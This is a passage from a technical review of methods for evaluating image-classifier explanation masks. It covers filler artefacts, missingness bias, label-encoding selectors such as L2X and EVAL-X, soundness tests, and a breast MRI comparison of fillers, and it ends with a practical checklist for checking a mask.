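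The second check used 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Li and colleagues altered heat maps in several ways, such as raising or lowering every score by 0.6, and measured how far apart the resulting curves were. The average distance was 0.503 for completeness and 0.183 for precision, but 0.019 for deletion and 0.014 for ROAD.

This shows that the new measures respond to changes that rank-based tests barely register, but not that they respond correctly. Adding 0.6 to every pixel's score raises all the scores to at least 0.6, so unless the map is then rescaled, every threshold from 0.6 down hides the entire photograph. The altered map gets the full drop in accuracy, even though the addition contains no information about which pixels matter.

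The same effect may also affect comparisons between methods. Fong and colleagues' fixed-area masks did well on completeness, and Li and colleagues recommend such methods for clinical medicine, where missing a relevant feature can have serious consequences. But those masks are nearly binary, so a threshold of 0.9 hides most of the marked region. Integrated gradients tends to give high scores to scattered pixels, so the same threshold hides much less of the image.

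Li and colleagues test precision by revealing pixels from the highest score down and counting each new batch as wrongly marked if accuracy rises by less than one percentage point. This test also penalises maps for marking redundant evidence. For the "A or B" classifier, revealing B does not raise accuracy once A is visible, so a map that marks both loses precision for including B.

Some omissions don't affect the completeness measure. For the two-of-three classifier, hiding A and B causes the same drop as hiding the whole picture. This doesn't contradict the assumption, which applies only when performance differs, but the measure doesn't reveal that a mask of A and B left out C. A researcher could find C by restoring B, since the label stays when only A is hidden but disappears when C is hidden too.

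### The mask that covers the whole image

A mask of the entire image leaves no evidence outside it, so any test based only on what remains will score it highly. An October 2026 experiment in *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (Dadras, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows the size of this effect. Three experts marked the regions that explain why a photograph has a composition label such as "diagonal" or "symmetric". The researchers then hid these regions from a network trained to recognise nine such labels, either by blurring them or by filling them with the photograph's average colour. The table gives the average drop in the class score before the network converts it into a probability.

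| Region hidden | Share of image | Drop with blur | Drop with average colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' masks | 28% | 1.02 | 2.03 |
| Random masks of the same area | 28% | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Edge-based masks | 32% | 1.10 | 2.25 |
| Masks from a trained network | 32% | 1.16 | 2.80 |
| Whole image | 100% | 2.31 | 4.08 |

Hiding the whole image provides a useful maximum drop for comparison, but it doesn't show which parts the network used. Dadras and colleagues call it "an upper control, not an evidence mask". The experts' masks produced 44% of that maximum drop with blur and 50% with the average colour, so the network was probably also responding to content outside them. The masks record what people saw, not what the network used, so this is not a fault in them.

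The random masks are a fairer comparison. The experts' masks caused drops five to six times as large as random masks of equal area, so their location mattered and not just their size. The control should also have a similar shape, because scattered pixels and rectangles performed so differently in Song and colleagues' experiment. The edge-based masks caused slightly larger drops than the experts' masks, but they also covered slightly more of the image.

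Another option is to penalize larger masks. Dividing the drop by the share of the image hidden gives 3.6 for the experts' masks and 2.3 for blurring the whole image, which reverses their order. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar measure, the Compact Activation Score, which is higher when a small area has a large effect on the prediction.

Penalising area when testing a mask can favour masks that leave evidence out, as the area penalty does during optimisation. If each patch of the two-of-three classifier covers a tenth of the picture, the drop divided by the area is 5 for a mask of A and B but 3.3 for a mask of all three. Comparing only masks of equal area removes this bias towards smaller masks, but a mask of A, B and a patch of grass still causes the same drop as a mask of A, B and C.

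## How the filler and the shape of the mask distort the tests

Every test that hides part of an image also adds something to it. The classifier's output may change because the hidden content mattered, because the filler affects the classifier, or because the outline of the hidden region resembles something. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) separates these three causes, of which only the first concerns the evidence the mask covers.

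The same distortion has opposite effects in the two tests, because a mask looks complete if the output falls sharply on the masked-out image, but looks good if the output is preserved on the masked-in image. Gupta and colleagues' completeness score measures the second of these.

| Distortion | Masked-out test: the mask looks | Masked-in test: the mask looks |
|---|---|---|
| Grey or black patches disrupt the classifier | more complete | less complete |
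| Blur leaves recognisable content | less complete | more complete |
| Generated filler restores the object | less complete | more complete |
| Generated filler adds an object of another class | more complete | less complete |
| The outline signals the original label | less complete | more complete |
| The outline signals another label | more complete | less complete |

### Grey and black patches

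In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues blacked out small squares of ImageNet photographs at random. With half of each photograph hidden, ResNet-50 often returned one of a few unrelated labels, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton". Its labels also changed quickly when they hid the least relevant squares first.

They then hid the squares ranked highest by four explanations, which came from ResNet-50 itself, a copy trained from another starting point, a different network and random numbers. Hiding the squares changed ResNet-50's label at about the same rate in all four cases, so this test could not distinguish a real explanation from a random one. Gupta and colleagues found something similar on Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet. A random map had a deletion score of 0.45, better than Dabkowski and Gal's method (0.48) and Fong and Vedaldi's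 (0.58).

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives a medical example. A classifier correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changed the label to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. A mask of those irrelevant parts would pass the necessity test without covering any of the tumour.

Both groups measure the problem by comparing how often the classifier returns each label before and after random hiding. If p_c is the share of intact images with label c and q_c is the share after hiding, the bias is

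Σ_c q_c · log(q_c / p_c).

If "healthy" rises from 50% to 90% of the labels, the bias is 0.37. The bias would be zero if equal numbers of scans switched in each direction, however many errors there were. Some rise in "healthy" labels is also reasonable, because random hiding sometimes covers the tumour.

### Blur and generated content

Blurring avoids abrupt patches but removes less information. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that a classifier can rely heavily on a region and still give almost the same output when that region is only partly degraded. A mask that covers all the evidence may then appear to have missed some.

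Filling the mask with generated content causes a similar problem. If a mask hides a dog's snout, an image generator may draw a new one, because a snout is the most likely thing to find there. The classifier's label then stays the same and the snout looks unnecessary, even though the classifier may have used it. The test does show a fact about the data, which is that the rest of the picture implies a snout.

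The generator can also introduce new evidence. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) describes a test that fills the hidden region with content from the classifier's second-choice class. The test hides at most 50% of the image, because the generator often just adds another object when more is hidden. That object could change the label even if all the original evidence were still visible.

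### What the outline reveals

Blacking out a pair of sunglasses leaves a black shape that looks like sunglasses. To measure this effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi hid objects in photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. They first used a mask with the object's exact outline, then cut that mask into quarters and moved each to the opposite corner. The filler and the size of the hidden area stayed the same, but the outline no longer matched the object.

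For sunglasses and obelisks, accuracy fell much less with black or grey filler than with a method designed to conceal the outline. Someone looking only at the black or grey results might conclude that the classifier recognised these objects from their surroundings. The filler's colour can also make accuracy fall further than the loss of the object would explain. With black filler, for example, the classifier often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse.

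Retraining makes the outline a bigger problem, because a new network can learn which class each outline goes with. Li and colleagues showed this with positions they had planted. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, had already found it in ordinary heat maps. They turned heat maps for CIFAR-10 into binary masks and trained a network on the masks alone, without any image pixels. It identified the right class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network trained on whole images.

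Rong and colleagues explain the effect with mutual information, I(A; B), which is the amount that knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. For class C, mask M and masked-out image x′,

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The first term on the right is the information in the visible pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask itself, and the third is the information the mask would add to the masked-out image. With a flat grey filler, the mask is easy to recover from the image, so the third term is zero and the test counts all the information in the mask as evidence left outside it.

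Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A mask that covers the object exactly leaves no useful pixels visible, so the first term is zero. But the position of the grey patch gives the answer, so the second term is 1 bit. A retrained network would be 100% accurate, so a perfect mask would appear to have missed all the evidence.

### Masks for labels the classifier rejects

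Gupta and colleagues tested whether a masking method could also produce a convincing mask for a wrong label. If it can, a masked-in image that returns the right label is weak evidence that the visible region explains the decision. They call this property soundness, though they don't mean the precision that Li and colleagues call by the same name. With g as the average probability from their completeness test, a heat map is β-sound for label a if

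g ≤ f_a(x) / β.

Soundness requires g to be low when the classifier rejects a label. The soundness score is f_a(x) divided by g, capped at 1. In the main experiments, any f_a(x) below 0.001 is raised to 0.001 before dividing.

Soundness can fail badly, as two CIFAR-10 images show. The classifier gave the correct labels, "ship" and "bird", probabilities of at least 0.99. It gave "cat" for the ship and "frog" for the bird probabilities of at most 0.00001. Gupta and colleagues then optimised masks for these wrong labels, and the average probability rose to about 0.18 for "cat" and 0.71 for "frog", which gives soundness scores of about 0.006 and 0.001. With masks for the correct labels, the average probabilities were about 0.94 and 0.90, so testing only those labels would not have exposed the failure.

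The positions of the grey pixels can distort the test by acting as a signal, which is a mask artefact. A mask can also distort the test by showing real content selectively. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that adds up its inputs. Suppose six neighbouring patches contribute +2, −1, +2, −1, +2 and −1 to a label, for a total of 3. A mask that shows only the three negative patches gives −3 and reverses the decision, although everything it shows is real. If the mask must show a single run of at least two patches, no choice gives a negative total. Gupta and colleagues prove more generally that a mask restricted to one interval of suitable length can usually support the right label but not the wrong one.

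Smoothness penalties have a similar effect because they discourage scattered masks. In the desk photograph described earlier, the classifier gave "desktop computer" a probability of only 0.13.

| Heat map | Completeness for "desk" | Average for "desktop computer" | Soundness for "desktop computer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong smoothness penalty | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| Weak smoothness penalty | 1 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
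| Phang and colleagues' method | 0.64 | about 0.08 | 1 |

The weakly smoothed map has the best completeness score, but its method also makes the probability of "desktop computer" look more than twice as high as the classifier's estimate. The soundness score is informative only for methods that make a separate mask for each label. Phang and colleagues' method, which has the perfect soundness score in the last row, returns the same mask for every label, so it never makes one to support a wrong label. Even a random map had a soundness score of 0.69 on Imagenette.

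Gupta and colleagues' own method fills the hidden area with pixels from random training images, so the visible region must support the label despite a competing image. It draws ten new images at each of 2,000 steps. The table shows how their choices affected the average Imagenette score, using each image's worst label. The test itself always used grey filler.

| Version | Completeness | Soundness |
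|---|---|---|
| Random-image filler, strong smoothness penalty, coarse mask | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Same, but grey filler | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Same, but weaker smoothness penalty | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Same, but full-resolution mask | 0.86 | 0.58 |

On CIFAR-10, raising the smoothness penalty from 0 to 0.1 increased soundness from 0.17 to 0.57 and lowered completeness from 0.92 to 0.77. The penalty may also reduce how much of the evidence the mask covers, because it increases with every boundary in the mask and so discourages marking small, separate pieces of genuine evidence as well as false patterns.

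### Selectors that encode the label

A trained selector can use the mask to encode the label. Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on handwritten digits and allowed it to pass on only one of the 784 pixels. Its predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits, because the selector had classified each digit from the whole image and encoded the answer in the position of the chosen pixel. Jethani and colleagues prove that one pixel is enough for such a code when the image fully determines the label and there are at least as many pixels as classes.

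The EVAL-X check trains a separate evaluator on random masks, just as REAL-X trains its predictor, to keep the evaluator from learning how the selector's masks encode the prediction. It then runs the evaluator on those masks.

| Selector | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

On chest X-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart, L2X fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, close to guessing. Two radiologists ranked the masks from four methods on 50 X-rays by whether each mask showed enough for a diagnosis. On average, they ranked REAL-X 1.08 and L2X 3.57, where 1 is best.

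A low EVAL-X score can also mean that the evaluator was trained on few masks that show so few pixels. When each of 784 pixels has a 50% chance of staying visible, nearly all training masks show between 350 and 434 pixels. The low score is still convincing evidence against L2X, because one pixel's brightness can't identify a digit.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the problem more exactly. A mask encodes the label if knowing which pixels it selected helps predict the label, even for someone who already knows those pixels' values. In their example, a, b and c are coin flips. The label matches a 90% of the time when c is heads, and matches b 90% of the time when c is tails. The mask shows only a when c is heads and only b when c is tails. Someone who knows only the value of a can predict the label with 70% accuracy,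 but also knowing that the mask selected a raises this to 90%.

This mask leaves out c, which affects every label, but the two coins outside the mask carry no information about the label, so the mask gets the best possible score on ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test. ROAR can therefore make a good mask look incomplete when the mask's outline reveals the label, and it can give a perfect score to a mask that omits evidence the selector has already used.

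EVAL-X gives its best possible score only to masks that don't encode the label, but it can fail when masks must be small. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), ten-word explanations for film reviews, built to encode the label, reached 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X and escaped detection. Puli and colleagues therefore add a penalty for the information that the selection itself carries.

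REAL-X also showed encoding. In composite images, a coloured patch determined which of two animal pictures decided the label. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it always selected the animal picture that decided the label and left out the coloured patch. No single patch could have covered all the evidence, but the mask did not show that the colour mattered.

### Removing a region inside the network

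Layer masking, Balasubramanian and Feizi's method for convolutional networks, applies the mask at every layer and not just to the image:

1. Set the hidden values to zero.
2. Extend the visible values slightly past the edge by averaging their neighbours, so that there is no sharp boundary.
3. Apply the layer, and update the mask to show which of its outputs depend on at least one visible value.
4. Pass the outputs and the new mask to the next layer.

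ResNet-50 stayed over 70% accurate with half the small squares in each ImageNet photograph removed at random. Averaged over all amounts of removal, accuracy was 57.7% with layer masking, 24.0% with grey filler and 18.1% with black. Layer masking also gave the lowest accuracy when the mask's outline matched the object and the highest when the outline was broken up, so the network relied less on the outline. Training on images with grey patches helped the network handle the unfamiliar filler, but it still appeared to use the outline for some classes, including sunglasses.

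In the third step, an output counts as visible if any of its inputs was, so small holes can close up after several layers. The network then partly uses values extended from the surroundings.

With a vision transformer, a researcher can drop image patches (tokens) without using a filler. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer kept most of its original labels even with large parts of the image missing. Removing the patches ranked highest by the transformer's explanations also changed its label faster than removing random patches, which was not the case for ResNet-50. Attention masking instead keeps the tokens but blocks the network from using them. Dropping tokens works only for whole patches, and the remaining tokens still carry their positions, so a network could in principle infer the mask's outline.

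Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and fit a linear adjustment to its outputs, which predicts the intact image's label from the scores for a partly hidden version. On medical images, text and tables, this reduced the bias towards particular classes. However, the adjustment learns to restore the original label even when the decisive evidence is hidden, which could make a complete mask look incomplete.

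### Fillers designed for testing

Rong and colleagues' test, ROAD, uses a filler that is hard to recognise. Each hidden pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the directly adjacent ones and 1/12 for the diagonal ones. If some neighbours are hidden too, the program solves for all the hidden pixels together. It then adds a little noise.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight heat-map methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. When they filled the removed pixels with a fixed colour, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0, where 1 means identical and −1 means reversed. With the new filler it was about 0.6. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely (0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders), so they dropped the retraining, which cut the time to test one method from 65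 minutes to 33 seconds. The test is still used, for example in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026).

Filling from neighbours can restore evidence, especially when the hidden pixels are scattered. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, raise this objection and propose Adversarial Information Masking. They first make an altered copy of the image, x_adv, with small changes chosen to increase the classifier's error. They then copy only the marked pixels from it:

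x′ = x⊙(1−M) + x_adv⊙M.

They compared this with zero filler and a version of ROAD's filler on images, sound and recordings of brain activity, using three measures of reliability:

- Random bias: with a random ranking, removing the top-ranked or bottom-ranked features first should lower accuracy equally.
- Ranking consistency: the two removal orders should rank the explanation methods similarly.
- Stability: scores should vary little between datasets and networks.

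Random bias was generally closest to zero with the new filler. Its rankings were the most consistent in 30 of 48 combinations of dataset, network and type of feature. For images its lead was narrow, with 5 of 9 combinations against 4 for ROAD's filler. The top-ranked method also depended on the filler. For images, it was SmoothGrad-CAM++ with adversarial filler and Grad-CAM with the other two.

These measures don't establish that a filler is neutral. If a ranking is random, its top and bottom features are both random samples, so the two accuracy curves should match on average even if the filler badly disrupts the classifier. Hsieh and colleagues caution that consistent rankings can result from information the filler leaves behind. The adversarial pixels also push the classifier away from its label. For the "A or B" classifier, placing them in A alone could overturn the decision, so a mask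 of A would look complete even though B was untouched.

### Four fillers on breast scans

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, September 2026) shows how much these choices matter. The study used 1,022 breast MRI scans labelled as having no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. The researchers trained a transformer on 792 of the scans and tested seven explanation methods on 116. They hid the highest-ranked patches in steps of 5%, either by attention masking or by replacing them with very dark values, very bright values or each scan's minimum intensity. The table gives the average confidence during deletion for three of the methods and a random ranking, where lower is better.

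| Ranking | Very dark | Minimum intensity | Very bright | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With the very dark filler, all the rankings score close to 0.33, the average for an output that does not depend on the image and favors none of the three classes. HiResCAM does slightly worse than random with this filler but clearly better than random with attention masking, where the best methods are further ahead. The dark patches probably disrupted the classifier wherever they appeared.

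Poolpol and colleagues found a second pitfall in comparing class-specific maps with maps that are the same for every class. Grad-CAM makes a separate map for each class, while Attention Rollout, which scored 0.413, does not. Averaging Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes worsened its score from 0.336 to 0.475, so its advantage over Attention Rollout came from information about the class.

The ranking of the methods also depended on which part of the deletion curve was measured. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied over the full curve, but Gradient Attention Rollout was slightly better over the first 30%. The study covers one task and one network with an accuracy of only 57%, so this ranking may not hold elsewhere.

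### A procedure for checking a mask

Several simple controls can reveal most of these distortions:

1. Replace the whole image with each filler. If the original label survives, the filler leaves too much information to be useful.
2. Test the mask with several fillers, such as a flat colour, blur and neighbour averaging, and remove the region inside the network if possible. *MambaLIFT* (2026) follows this approach by repeating its main test, which uses the average colour, with blur and the same heat maps.
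3. For each filler, hide random regions with the same area and a similar shape. Moving the mask elsewhere or breaking it into quarters gives a suitable control.
4. Use the same method to make masks for labels the classifier rejects. If these masks raise the wrong labels sharply, a high score for the right label means little.
5. When comparing several methods, rank them separately with each filler and check whether the rankings agree.

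Suppose a classifier's confidence in "dog" is 0.95 on the intact photograph, and a researcher gets these results after hiding the mask or a control region:

| Filler | Mask hidden | Control region hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Blur | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Neighbour averaging | 0.55 | 0.92 |

Hiding the control region with grey has almost the same effect as hiding the mask, so the grey result is weaker evidence for the mask than it looks. With the other fillers, the mask's location does matter, though the confidence remains fairly high. If blurring the whole photograph lowers it to 0.05, the blurred content alone isn't enough for the label, and evidence outside the mask is the more likely explanation for the remaining confidence.

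For the last step, the researcher can use the rank correlation

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. If two fillers rank four methods identically except for swapping the top two, ρ is 0.8. Agreement between grey and black is weak support, because both can disrupt the classifier in the same way. Agreement between grey and blur is more convincing, because in a masked-out test grey tends to make masks look too complete and blur tends to make them look incomplete.
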